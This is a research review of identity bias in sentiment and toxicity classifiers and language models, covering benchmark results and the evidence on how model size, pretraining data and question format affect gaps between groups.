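Much of this research uses the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a set of 8,640 short English sentences that Kiritchenko and Mohammad wrote from 11 templates. Seven templates have slots for a person and an emotion word, as in "The conversation with [person] was [emotion word]". The other four have only the person slot, as in "I saw [person] in the market". The person slot takes one of 60 expressions: 20 first names associated with African Americans, 20 associated with European Americans, and ten pairs of phrases such as "my sister" and "my brother". Each template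 with an emotion slot uses 20 emotion words and so produces 1,200 sentences, while each of the others produces 60.

The corpus served as a hidden test in SemEval-2018, a competition for language-processing systems. The organisers told teams to run their systems on an extra test set without saying where it came from, and revealed its purpose only afterwards, so nobody could tune a system to pass. Fifty teams made 219 submissions, each for one of five tasks: rating a tweeter's anger, fear, joy, sadness or general positivity. The "two hundred systems" in the paper's title therefore count some teams more than once.

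For each submission, Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared 1,584 pairs of scores for gender and 144 for race. They tested whether the average difference differed significantly from zero, using a strict cut-off because they ran 438 tests.

| Task | Higher for women | Higher for men | No significant gender difference | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names | No significant race difference |
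|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 21 | 13 | 12 | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 12 | 23 | 11 | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Joy | 25 | 8 | 12 | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Sadness | 18 | 16 | 12 | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Positivity | 22 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 29 | 3 |

Of the submissions, 167 (76%) consistently scored one gender higher and 186 (85%) consistently scored one race higher. Most of them rated sentences with African American names as angrier, more fearful, sadder and less joyful, and 29 of 36 submissions rated those sentences as less positive. The gender results were more mixed. Sentences about women more often scored higher on joy and positivity, while sentences about men more often scored higher on fear.

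The average differences were small. In the submissions with a significant gender difference, the average gap was at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gaps for race were smaller. On positivity, the pairs that favoured European American names had an average gap of 0.009, and those that favoured African American names had one of 0.003. The paper's most quoted figure, 0.34, is the largest gap that any submission produced, and it comes from the gender results. Changing one word can occasionally move a score by a third of the scale, but that is more than ten times the typical gap.

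Race effects were thus more common than gender effects but smaller. The method may explain part of this. Most gender comparisons compared one sentence with another, while each race comparison compared the average over 20 names with the average over 20 others. Averaging reduces the effect of unusual scores for single names, which shrinks extreme differences and makes small, consistent ones easier to detect.

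A submission could score men and women differently and still show no significant difference overall, because gaps in opposite directions cancelled out. On the anger task, the 12 submissions without a significant difference had average gaps of about 0.04 in each direction, roughly twice those of the submissions that consistently favoured women. Most of the 12 also did poorly on the competition's real tweets.

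The more accurate systems seem to have had smaller gaps, though not to have eliminated them. On positivity, the top ten or so reacted less to a change of gender or name than less accurate ones did, but their small reactions usually went in the same direction. In the race test, only one of the top five submissions on anger and one of the top five on fear showed no significant difference. On the other three tasks, all of the top five showed one.

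These systems predate large language models, and the study did not compare them by size. Many combined a neural network's representation of the tweet with lists of emotional words. Kiritchenko and Mohammad also tested a simple baseline that learned only from single words in the competition's own training tweets. Its race gaps were tiny, with a spread below 0.002, and on every task except joy they ran opposite to those of most submissions. The common pattern against African American names therefore probably came from the outside resources that the teams added, such as word lists and representations learned from other text.

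### Age, disability and other groups

The Equity Evaluation Corpus covers two genders and two races. In 2018, Díaz, Johnson and colleagues studied age bias using 121 sentences in which they changed only the age-related words. *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of test methods, reports that most of the sentiment algorithms the researchers tested had a significant age bias. Another survey, *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), reports that the algorithms treated several terms for old age as negative and often treated terms for youth as positive. It also describes a 2018 study by Thelwall that looked at the gender of a text's author rather than the people the text mentions. Thelwall found that sentiment systems were somewhat less accurate on customer reviews by men than on those by women.

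*BTC-SAM* (Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 popular ready-made classifiers from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and covered seven kinds of identity. Each test case was a set of matching sentences about different groups, and a classifier failed if it gave any two of them different labels or scores more than 0.2 apart. This counts only large shifts, so most of the gaps in the 2018 competition would have passed.

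On CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs that crowd workers wrote, the average failure rate was 31% for disability and 20% for sexual orientation. For age, gender, nationality, race and religion, it was between 11% and 13%. Disability stands out for sentiment, as it did for toxicity. However, some of the pairs do not deserve equal scores. In one pair, one sentence repeats a stereotype about Asian people's eyes and the other applies it to white people.

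The researchers also had language models write new test sentences. Disability again had the highest failure rate, at 21% compared with 6% for gender, but this comparison is less fair. Disability cases had more chances to fail because each could have four versions of a sentence (blind, deaf, autistic and wheelchair user), while gender cases had two. Some versions also differed in more than the group they named. In one case, a blind student made "tactile" paintings while an autistic student made "vibrant" ones, and "vibrant" is itself a positive word.

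Wording also affected the results. A pair of sentences about someone immersed in coding, one with "he" and one with "she", passed in its original form but failed when reworded to begin "Immersed in coding". On average, rewording exposed about 58 failures per classifier that the original sentences had missed, so a short list of templates probably understates how often these classifiers react to identity.

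### Other languages and borrowed training data

*Bias Beyond English* extended the 2018 templates to Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and German. Translation alone was not enough, because Spanish and German mark gender in more words than English does and because prejudice has different targets in different countries. The German sentences name groups such as Turks, and the Spanish ones use first names common among migrants. The researchers tested only gender in Chinese because they had no comparable source for other groups.

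The classifiers were trained on Amazon reviews rated one to five stars, with the same type of model and amount of data for every language. The English classifiers tended to have the smallest gaps, so a test in English alone may understate the bias of a method that companies use worldwide.

The same experiment compared pretrained BERT with a simpler classifier trained only on the labelled reviews. The simpler one had the largest gaps in every language, for both gender and race. Its errors were also more drastic. The German version often switched from "very positive" to "very negative" when a sentence mentioned a minority, whereas the German BERT model more often moved from neutral to negative.

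Pretraining did not always help when the text came from many languages. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023), in *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, studied a common way to save on labelling: developers take a multilingual model, fine-tune it on English reviews and apply it directly to, say, Japanese. To find out where any new bias came from, they compared three classifiers for each language:

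- The first had both its pretraining and its labelled reviews in the target language.
- The second replaced the pretrained model with a multilingual one but kept the same reviews.
- The third used the multilingual model and English reviews only.

Any change between the first and second must come from the multilingual model, and any change between the second and third must come from the English reviews.

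The third classifier was usually more biased than the first, and the increase usually appeared with the multilingual model. The clearest case was the German test on minorities, where the second classifier gave many sentences the lowest possible score when they mentioned a minority. In the Spanish test on migrants' names, the English reviews caused the increase. As the researchers had predicted, the effect on gender bias depended on grammar. The multilingual model raised gender bias in English, Chinese and Japanese and lowered it in Spanish and German, where more words agree in gender. For race and migration, the average gap never went against the majority group in any language or model.

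The third classifier learned from more than two million labelled reviews and the first from 200,000, while the researchers kept the number of parameters as similar as they could. The extra reviews did not reduce the bias. But they were in another language, so the experiment cannot show how ten times as many Japanese reviews would affect the bias of a Japanese classifier.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues use 3% of the scale, a figure taken from the 2018 averages, as a rough guide to whether a gap is large. On a five-star scale this is 0.12 stars, equivalent to taking one star from 12 of every 100 reviews that mention a minority.

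### Smaller and larger versions of the same model

The evidence on model size is thinner for sentiment than for toxicity. Jentzsch and Turan (2023), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, made the most direct comparison of model sizes for an ordinary identity, but their largest model has only 355 million parameters. They fine-tuned seven pretrained models on IMDB film reviews. They made two versions of each test review, one with only male terms and one with only female terms, and compared their sentiment scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

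The table gives the average gap, regardless of direction, for classifiers trained on unaltered reviews and tested with the longest list of gendered words, which has 341 pairs.

| Pretrained model | Parameters | Layers | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 6 | 0.0047 |
| BERT base | 110 million | 12 | 0.0056 |
| BERT large | 340 million | 24 | 0.0082 |
| RoBERTa base | 125 million | 12 | 0.0036 |
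| RoBERTa large | 355 million | 24 | 0.0044 |
| ALBERT base | 11 million | 12 | 0.0089 |
| ALBERT large | 17 million | 24 | 0.0172 |

Within each family, the larger model has the larger gap. Jentzsch and Turan repeated the comparison with shorter word lists and with training reviews in which they had removed or balanced the gendered words. The large version had the larger gap in 22 of the 27 comparisons between a base model and its large version, and one was a tie. The base model had the larger gap in the other four, all of which involved ALBERT or RoBERTa.

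The pattern does not hold across families. ALBERT has by far the fewest parameters but the largest gaps, while RoBERTa large has the most parameters and some of the smallest gaps. ALBERT reuses the same parameters in all its layers, so it can have 24 layers with few parameters. If size matters here, the number of layers may matter more than the number of parameters, and the choice of family matters more than either.

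Even the trend within families warrants caution, because the gaps are tiny and each figure comes from a single trained classifier. The largest gap is under 2% of the scale, and most are under 1%. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that sentiment classifiers that differed only in their random starting values could be equally accurate yet differ substantially in bias, so they trained each of theirs five times and combined the results. A difference of a few thousandths between BERT base and BERT large might not appear in a second run, but all nine such differences go in the same direction, which is harder to dismiss.

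The direction of the bias also varied. Of the 63 classifiers in the whole study, 41 significantly favoured the male version and 16 the female. More accurate classifiers tended to have smaller gaps (correlation −0.48). This fits the 2018 competition better than it fits a simple rule that stronger models are more biased. Removing the gendered words from the training reviews made little difference to the gaps. Jentzsch and Turan conclude that the bias came mostly from the pretrained models.

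Developers distill a model by training a smaller one to imitate it, as they did to make DistilBERT from BERT. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that distilled classifiers were less biased in most languages and tests, though their F1, a measure of accuracy, was on average about one point out of 100 lower. Distillation reduced the race gaps of cross-lingual classifiers. It also reduced the gender gaps of classifiers trained in one language, but increased those of cross-lingual classifiers in German, Spanish and Chinese. Distillation changes how a model learns as well as its size, so the benefit may not come from the smaller size.

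Both comparisons lean towards less bias in smaller models. The simple classifiers in *Bias Beyond English* showed the opposite pattern, since they were far smaller than BERT and much more biased. But they also had no pretraining, which is a more likely explanation than size for so large a difference.

### Large language models as sentiment classifiers

Kardkovács and colleagues also ran their tests on three small general language models. The table compares these models' failure rates with the range for the 14 ready-made classifiers.

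| Test | 14 classifiers | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion parameters) | Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion) | Mistral-7B (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity Evaluation Corpus, gender | 1.3–24.6% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 5.2% |
| Equity Evaluation Corpus, race | 2.5–29.8% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 5.7–20.6% | 2.2% | 17.9% | 19.8% |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 6.2–19.4% | 2.4% | 17.8% | 21.3% |
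| CrowS-Pairs, disability | 20.0–41.7% | 4.4% | 23.3% | 26.6% |
| CrowS-Pairs, sexual orientation | 6.0–32.1% | 4.8% | 21.4% | 28.5% |

On the 2018 templates of the Equity Evaluation Corpus, the language models look much better than most of the older classifiers. On CrowS-Pairs, which has longer and more openly stereotyped sentences, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B were no better than the older classifiers, and on race Mistral-7B was worse than all 14. A developer who tested them only on the templates would have missed this.

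The differences across each row may not be due to size, because the three models come from different developers and differ in their training. The smallest model's low rates are also hard to interpret without its accuracy, since a model that labeled every sentence neutral would pass every counterfactual test but be useless as a classifier.

Two families of much larger models allow a better comparison, though for a different kind of identity. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, asked models how positive a news sentence was towards the person it named. They inserted the names of 1,319 real politicians into each of 450 sentences and repeated this in six languages with seven models, for nearly 25 million classifications. They chose sentences that would make sense with any of the names, so a model should have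 rated each sentence the same whichever name it contained.

To measure how far a model fell short of this, they used entropy, which is zero when every name gets the same label and rises as the labels become more evenly mixed. With m sentences, and with Yᵢ for the labels that sentence i received across all the names, the inconsistency is

IC = (1/m) × Σ H(Yᵢ)

where H is the entropy. If half the names in a sentence came out as positive and half as neutral, that sentence would contribute 1 bit. Every model was inconsistent in every language. The measure has no direction, so Elbouanani and colleagues also compared average sentiment by political alignment. The models generally favoured politicians of the left and centre over those of the right and far right, most strongly in English, French and Spanish.

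The larger models were more accurate but also more biased. Qwen-72B and Llama 3-70B gave lower scores to right-wing and far-right politicians than Qwen-7B and Llama 3-8B did, and higher scores to left, centre-left and centre-right politicians. In Arabic, Llama 3-8B had no significant bias against the far right, but Llama 3-70B did. Qwen-72B's answers also agreed more across languages than Qwen-7B's, so its bias was more consistent as well as stronger.

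It is unclear how far this applies to words such as "Muslim" or "deaf", because a politician's name brings a reputation with it, and a larger model has probably learned more about each politician. When Elbouanani and colleagues substituted invented names that suggested the same gender, age and country, most of the political differences disappeared and accuracy rose slightly. The remaining differences were closer to an identity gap in the usual sense, with slightly higher scores for female names than male ones, and lower scores for Russian and other non-Western names. The finding about size concerns the real names, and it rests on two pairs of models. Their training data are secret, so the researchers had to assume that the large and small versions learned from similar text.

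*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) also compared models of different sizes, but it measured how accurately they judged sentiment towards 30 topics, not how they treated social groups. On social topics, the AUC rose from 0.55, barely better than chance, for a Gemma model with one billion parameters to above 0.80 for the largest Gemma and Qwen models. The researchers also told the models to adopt various political roles, which affected the larger models' accuracy more. As with politicians' names, the larger models were better at the task and more responsive to political cues, but here the cue was a role in the instructions, not an identity mentioned in the text.

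All of these studies measure the sentiment a model assigns to text someone else has written. Other researchers ask a model to write about a group and then measure how positive its writing is. When Kardkovács and colleagues had language models write test sentences about various groups, including sentences built on stereotypes, 78% to 93% were positive, and the researchers had to ask for negative versions to balance the set. But a model that writes positively about every group may still lower a review's score because of a name in it. Studies of generated text also usually rely on an automatic sentiment or stance classifier, which may itself be biased, as Elbouanani and colleagues point out.

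## First view: larger models make fewer errors, so the gaps shrink

Jentzsch and Turan found slightly wider gender gaps in the larger version of most sentiment models they compared. For toxicity classifiers there is a plausible argument that the opposite should happen. Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, make it in roughly these steps:

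1. Classifiers use identity terms as shortcuts, cues that often accompany a label without being the reason for it.
2. Larger pretrained models rely less on shortcuts, because they learn more reliable rules for the task.
3. Researchers compute identity gaps from false positive and false negative rates, which count the same errors as accuracy does.
4. Larger models are more accurate, so their identity gaps should be smaller.

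In the Wikipedia data, "gay" was six times as common in toxic comments as in all comments, which supports the claim that classifiers use identity terms as shortcuts.

Ali and colleagues support the claim that size weakens shortcuts with evidence from a different task, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another. Fine-tuned models tend to predict that it does whenever the two sentences share most of their words. The HANS test set tests for this error with pairs such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". In a 2021 study by Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers, the largest BERT model was 23 percentage points more accurate on HANS than the smallest. But RoBERTa base was 19 points more accurate than BERT base, which is nearly the same size. RoBERTa's developers had pretrained it on more text, which seems to have helped almost as much as extra parameters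 did.

### Average accuracy and the worst group

A classifier with no errors has no identity gaps, but one with fewer errors than another can still have larger gaps. If each text belongs to one group, the overall false positive rate is a weighted average:

FPR(all texts) = Σ over groups g of w(g) × FPR(g)

where w(g) is the group's share of the harmless texts. Small groups barely affect the total. In the comments Dixon and colleagues used, only about 0.2% of the harmless ones contained "gay". A classifier could flag every one of these and add just 0.2 percentage points to its overall false positive rate. A larger model could therefore become more accurate by improving on everything else.

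Treating the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity can even raise a classifier's accuracy, since most of the Wikipedia comments containing it were toxic. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves more generally that relying on a misleading cue can improve a regression model's performance when the test data resemble the training data.

A classifier can also do well on average but poorly on every identity group. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, measured how closely a toxicity classifier's scores matched the actual frequency of toxic comments. The error was 0.013 over all comments but higher for every identity group, by 0.029 to 0.134.

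The argument works better if "accuracy" means worst-group accuracy. Researchers calculate this by dividing texts by both label and identity, so that harmless comments mentioning an identity form one group and toxic comments mentioning it form another. They then take the lowest accuracy in any group. If this is 90%, no group has an error rate above 10%, and the equalized odds difference cannot exceed 0.10. One group's error rate may still be several times another's. The first view therefore depends on whether larger models do better on their worst group as well as on average.

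### Four sizes of BERT

Ali and colleagues tested their argument on BERT models with 11.3, 29.1, 41.7 and 110.1 million parameters. Using one family avoided the differences in architecture that complicate Baldini and colleagues' comparison. They pretrained each size on English Wikipedia, on a large web scrape called CC-100, and on both in alternation, for twelve models in total. They trained every model for 8,000 steps and used the same text for all four sizes, so the comparison separates model size from the amount of pretraining data.

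They then fine-tuned the models to recognise toxicity in 89,000 template sentences from Jigsaw. They used 75% of the sentences for training and the rest for validation and testing, and calculated a false positive rate for each of 50 identity terms.

With all three pretraining collections, the median false positive rate fell as the models grew, and the rates for different terms moved closer together. But the rates for "gay", "queer" and "homosexual" remained high outliers, whatever the model's size or pretraining text. The median does not reflect this, because it stays the same however high the top few rates are.

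Upstream bias, by contrast, mostly increased with model size. The researchers gave the pretrained models incomplete sentences such as "Muslim people are ___" and took the 20 most likely words for each blank. A sentiment classifier then rated the completed sentences, which tended to become more negative as the models grew. Models pretrained on CC-100 produced the most negative completions, often with words such as "stupid" and "sick", and those pretrained on Wikipedia produced the least negative.

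The pretraining text probably explains the difference between the collections. The researchers ran the same sentiment classifier on sentences from each and found that CC-100 was more negative than Wikipedia about nearly every group. They suspect that larger models pick up more of this negativity. The classifier may have its own identity biases, but the researchers used it throughout, so those biases would not easily explain a trend with model size.

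The results for gender were less uniform. The researchers compared how strongly each model associated "he" and "she" with 28 occupations. The gap grew slightly with size in models trained on Wikipedia, seemed to shrink in those trained on CC-100, and showed no consistent trend in those trained on both.

The most affected terms also differed before and after fine-tuning. The outliers beforehand were "elderly", "deaf" and "Muslim", none of which was among the three persistent outliers in the finished classifiers.

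### Limits of the template test

The main weakness of the downstream result is that the training and test sentences come from the same templates. Conversation AI describes the file as an evaluation set in *Unintended Bias Analysis*, the collection of research tools that includes it, and Dixon and colleagues used their templates for evaluation. Ali and colleagues instead split the file into training and test sets, so most of the test templates had probably appeared in training with other identity terms. A classifier could do well by learning which templates are toxic. If larger models learn this faster, their false positive rates will fall, but the improvement may not carry over to real comments.

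The reuse of templates also makes the three outliers harder to explain. Ali and colleagues suggest that these words probably appear disproportionately often in toxic sentences in the fine-tuning data. They draw on *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022), which traced most of the differences between groups to fine-tuning. But Steed and colleagues fine-tuned their toxicity classifier on about 130,000 real Wikipedia comments, which do have this imbalance.

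To avoid linking identity terms to toxicity, Dixon and colleagues put the same terms into the toxic and harmless templates and represented every group equally. "Gay" should therefore appear in as many harmless sentences as toxic ones, just like "Canadian". The version in their paper is smaller than the 89,000-sentence file, so confirming that the file is balanced would still require counting its terms. If it has the same design, each term has about 1,780 sentences, and a random split would typically keep the toxic share of its training sentences within one percentage point of 50%.

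Skewed fine-tuning data is therefore unlikely to explain the outliers. The models may have learned the association during pretraining, since people use "gay" and "queer" as insults online. But the models pretrained only on Wikipedia had the same outliers, and other terms did worst in the upstream test. Researchers could test this explanation by fine-tuning the same networks on the templates without pretraining them. If the three words remained outliers, pretraining could not be the cause. Steed and colleagues tried this with real comments and found that the bias against "gay" did not decrease, but the fine-tuning data in their experiment were enough to explain that bias.

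The models were also small and briefly trained. Ali and colleagues call their pretraining "quite rudimentary" and acknowledge that it produced weaker models than the publicly available ones. Their largest model has about a thousandth as many parameters as the larger gpt-oss-safeguard. The trend may not continue at greater sizes. In *HALF* (2025), which measures fairness in other applications, Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters did not become consistently fairer with size.

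### When size hurts the worst group

The best-known evidence against the first view comes from classifying photographs. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on two collections that each contained a shortcut. One task was to recognise blond hair in a collection where few blond people are men. The other was to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds when most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. The researchers gave rare combinations, such as blond men, more weight in training to counter the shortcuts.

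This worked for small models but not for large ones. In the hair colour task, the smallest network got 25.6% of its worst group wrong, while the largest networks got more than 60% wrong. In the bird task, a fairly small model had the lowest worst-group error, 26.6%, and models large enough to fit every training example had at least 42.4%. Average error still fell with size on both tasks.

Sagawa and colleagues attribute the difference to memorisation. A small network cannot memorise all the rare examples, so the extra weight pushes it towards a rule that also works for them. A large network can apply the shortcut to most photographs and memorise the exceptions. It then makes no errors on the training photographs but often misclassifies new photographs of blond men.

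In simulations, increasing model size hurt the worst group only if the shortcut matched the label in a large enough majority of examples and was at least as informative as the features that should determine the label. When the shortcut matched the label only half the time, the large models did better on the worst group than any small model.

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, found no such harm when they trained models without the extra weights. On the bird photographs, a pretrained 152-layer network had a worst-group error about 18% lower than an 18-layer one. Larger pretrained BERT models also did better on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" often signal a contradiction. Size made little difference on two tasks with photographs of faces, and it did not help networks without pretraining. None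 of the four tasks involved toxicity.

The two studies are compatible. Sagawa and colleagues also trained models without extra weights and found high worst-group error at every size. The weights helped small models, but this benefit disappeared in large ones. Pham and colleagues did not use the weights, so their small models never had this benefit. Pretraining also matters, since Pham and colleagues found consistent gains from size only in pretrained models.

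### Worst-group accuracy for toxicity

In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) tested toxicity classification by fine-tuning five pretrained BERT models, with 4.4 to 109 million parameters, on Civil Comments. They grouped the comments by toxicity label and by whether each mentioned any of eight identity categories.

| Training comments | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
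| Harmless, no identity mentioned | 148,186 | 55.1% |
| Harmless, identity mentioned | 90,337 | 33.6% |
| Toxic, no identity mentioned | 12,731 | 4.7% |
| Toxic, identity mentioned | 17,784 | 6.6% |

Harmless comments outnumber toxic ones by almost eight to one. Without a suitable correction for this imbalance, larger models did no better on the worst-performing group and sometimes did worse. The declines were largest on Civil Comments, even though average accuracy on the training data kept rising with model size.

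With a suitable correction, worst-group accuracy generally improved as models grew. The best method for BERT base was to discard harmless comments until three remained for each toxic one, then show the model both kinds equally often, which gave a worst-group accuracy of 77.6%. Keeping all the comments and repeating the toxic ones more often worked at first, but worst-group accuracy collapsed as training continued. LaBonte and colleagues believe the model was memorising the repeated comments. Even with the better method, worst-group accuracy on Civil Comments fell slightly once models were large enough to fit every training example.

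These gains do not necessarily mean smaller identity gaps. The worst group may well be one of the two toxic groups, since they have the fewest examples. In that case, the improvement came from catching more toxic comments, and the models may be no better at classifying harmless comments that mention an identity. A worst-group accuracy of 77.6% also means that accuracy could still differ between groups by up to 22.4 percentage points.

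Grouping all identities together also hides differences between terms. About 16% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8% of the others, so mentioning any identity is a weak clue to toxicity. "Gay" was a much stronger clue in the Wikipedia comments. If the simulations with artificial data apply here, larger models could make fewer errors on most identity terms and still fail on a few terms strongly linked to toxicity.

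Balanced examples may allow a better model to treat groups more equally. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, took networks that had learned shortcuts and retrained only the last layer, using equal numbers of examples from each group. On the bird photographs, worst-group accuracy rose from 68.8% to 91.1%. The network had already learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. After this retraining, image models with higher ordinary accuracy also had higher worst-group accuracy. This supports the idea that better models learn more useful features, but ordinary training on skewed data did not make full use of them.

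How long developers fine-tune a model may also affect the result. LaBonte and colleagues made 20 passes through Civil Comments to study memorisation, while Ali and colleagues made only three through their templates. Stopping early seemed to prevent the collapse from repeated toxic comments, so size may do less harm in classifiers trained briefly. A prompted classifier may have no labelled toxicity examples to memorise, so these experiments are weak evidence of how size affects it.

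## Second view: larger models learn more of the prejudice in their data

Prompted and fine-tuned classifiers both use models pretrained on web text, some of which is prejudiced. According to the second view, a larger model fits this text more closely and so learns more of its prejudice.

### Prejudice in web text

The best-known source for this view is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). It argues that web text over-represents racist, sexist and other prejudiced views because of who writes online and which pages developers keep. OpenAI, for example, collected the training text for GPT-2 by following links from Reddit. In a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Women and girls make up at most 15% of Wikipedia's editors, according to surveys the paper cites. Harassment drives other people off the large sites,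 and web crawlers are less likely to find the smaller sites where they write instead.

Filtering can make the imbalance worse. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a large collection of web text, excludes every page that contains any of about 400 "bad" words. Most of the words relate to sex, so the filter also removes pages that LGBTQ people write for each other. If filtering removes harmless uses of identity terms but leaves insults on other pages, the pretraining text will have the same kind of imbalance that Dixon and colleagues found in Wikipedia comments.

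Bender and colleagues expect the resulting associations to affect the decisions of any text classifier built on such a model. They consider this especially harmful because neither the users nor the people being judged can see it happening.

Their argument is mainly about the amount of training text, not the number of parameters. They recommend that developers collect only as much text as they can document. They also warn that very large models fit their training data closely, but their concern there is that the models may leak personal information. Tal, Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?*, explicitly argue that models with more parameters may pick up more of the bias in their training text because they can memorise more of it.

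### Fewer errors, but more of them stereotyped

Tal and colleagues first tested upstream bias. They gave pretrained RoBERTa and T5 models the sentence "___ worked as a/an [occupation]" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" in the blank. Models may prefer one pronoun whatever the occupation, so the researchers divided each probability by its value when the occupation was also blank. For an occupation in which most American workers are men, the score is

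log [ p(he | occupation) / p(he | blank) ] − log [ p(she | occupation) / p(she | blank) ]

and for one in which most are women, the two terms change places. A positive score means that the model's preference matches the stereotype. The average score rose with size in both families.

They then fine-tuned RoBERTa, T5 and DeBERTa models to judge whether one sentence implies another, and tested them on Winogender, a set of sentence pairs that differ only in a pronoun. In "The engineer informed the client that she would need more time", the pronoun refers to the engineer whether it is "she" or "he", so a model that gives different answers to the two versions has made a gender error.

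Larger models made fewer errors of all kinds, but gender errors usually made up a larger share of their errors. The table divides gender errors into those that follow a stereotype, such as failing to link "she" to the engineer, and those that go against one.

| Model | Gender errors as a share of all errors | Stereotyped errors | Anti-stereotyped errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa base | 20% | 17% | 3% |
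| DeBERTa large | 32% | 29% | 3% |
| DeBERTa xlarge | 41% | 41% | 0% |
| RoBERTa base | 17% | 11% | 6% |
| RoBERTa large | 22% | 21% | 1% |
| T5 base | 16% | 9% | 7% |
| T5 large | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| T5 3B | 17% | 16% | 1% |

The overall share of gender errors falls back in the largest T5 model, but the stereotyped share rises with size in all three families.

The share of errors that involve gender can rise even as the number of gender errors falls. If a small model makes 100 errors, 20 of them gendered, and a large one makes 40, 16 of them gendered, the share doubles from 20% to 40% although the large model makes fewer gender errors. The xlarge DeBERTa model made fewer gender errors than the base model even though their share doubled, so its total errors must have fallen by more than half. It is less clear whether it made fewer stereotyped errors. Their share rose from 17% to 41%, so their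 number fell only if total errors dropped by about three fifths or more.

When a tester measures an identity gap by comparing average results for men and women, a small model's stereotyped and anti-stereotyped errors partly cancel out. DeBERTa xlarge made almost no anti-stereotyped errors, so nearly all its gender errors add to the gap.

### What a model states and what it associates

Large models usually do not agree with a stereotype when asked about it directly. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares these answers with the associations the same model makes when the question does not name the groups. The paper tests six stereotypes, three about gender and one each about race, age and disability.

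To measure implicit stereotyping of race, for example, the researchers gave the model ten first names, five common among white people and five among black people, and asked it to choose two to complete a sentence such as "___ relates to good as ___ relates to bad". An answer counted as stereotyped if it paired a white name with "good" and a black name with "bad". To measure explicit stereotyping, they put the groups themselves into the blanks and asked the model how much it agreed, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They counted agreement as stereotyped. Each score is the share of stereotyped answers, from 0 to 1, with 200 trials for each stereotype.

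In pretrained Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, explicit stereotyping fell as model size increased, to 0.03 in the largest, while implicit stereotyping rose to about 0.72.

Neither score corrects for chance. A model that chose two of the ten names at random would give a stereotyped answer about 28% of the time (5/10 × 5/9). A model that understood the task well enough to take a name from each group, but had no preference, would give one 50% of the time. On the explicit test, random choices would count as agreement 40% of the time. Part of both trends could therefore come from larger models following the instructions better, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because 0.72 is well above 0.5.

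Meta also trained the models on different amounts of text, two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the Llama 2 models and about 15 trillion for the 405-billion-parameter model. A comparison across the whole series therefore can't separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of text.

The score of 0.03 also comes from a pretrained model that few people would use as a prompted classifier. After post-training, the 405-billion-parameter model averaged about 0.21 for explicit stereotyping and 0.68 for implicit stereotyping. Its answers agreed with stereotypes about men's and women's occupations 53% of the time. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues further trained two small Llama models to avoid harmful answers, which nearly eliminated explicit stereotyping but barely changed implicit stereotyping. Hofmann and colleagues also found this difference between explicit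 and implicit stereotyping in how models judge speakers of African American English.

### One group at a time, or two side by side

The format of the question can matter as much as the model. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, rewrote existing bias tests in two formats. The isolated format concerns one person or group, as in "Should the school hire Mary?" The comparative format forces a choice, as in "Should the school hire Mary or James?" In the main tests, the text has too little information to justify either answer.

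For each pair of options, + and −, they measured the parity gap:

PG = average over all pairs of [ P(+) − P(−) ]

where P(+) is the model's preference for the + option, estimated from 25 answers to each question. Zero means no preference, and 1 or −1 means that the model always prefers the same side. In comparative questions, the researchers presented the options in both orders and averaged the results.

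Models showed much larger preferences when they were forced to choose between two sentences. RedditBias contains pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences from Reddit. On this dataset, a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek built on Llama had a gender gap of 0.82 when it had to choose the odder sentence in each pair, compared with about 0.09 when it judged each sentence separately.

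Marcuzzi and colleagues then compared the size of the gap, ignoring its direction, with the number of parameters in 12 models. The table gives the correlations for forced choices, with asterisks marking the statistically significant ones.

| Forced choice | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sentence is odder? (StereoSet) | 0.692* | 0.798* | 0.732* |
| Which sentence is odder? (RedditBias) | 0.706* | 0.627* | 0.491 |
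| Who was the secretary? (BBQ) | 0.197 | 0.411 | 0.494 |
| Who should get an advantage? (DiscrimEvalGen) | 0.819* | 0.841* | 0.692* |
| Who wrote this toxic sentence? (DecodingTrust-Toxicity) | 0.325 | 0.024 | 0.585* |

Larger models had stronger preferences in nine of the 15 cases. For race, in the task of guessing who wrote a toxic sentence, the correlation between model size and strength of preference was only 0.024.

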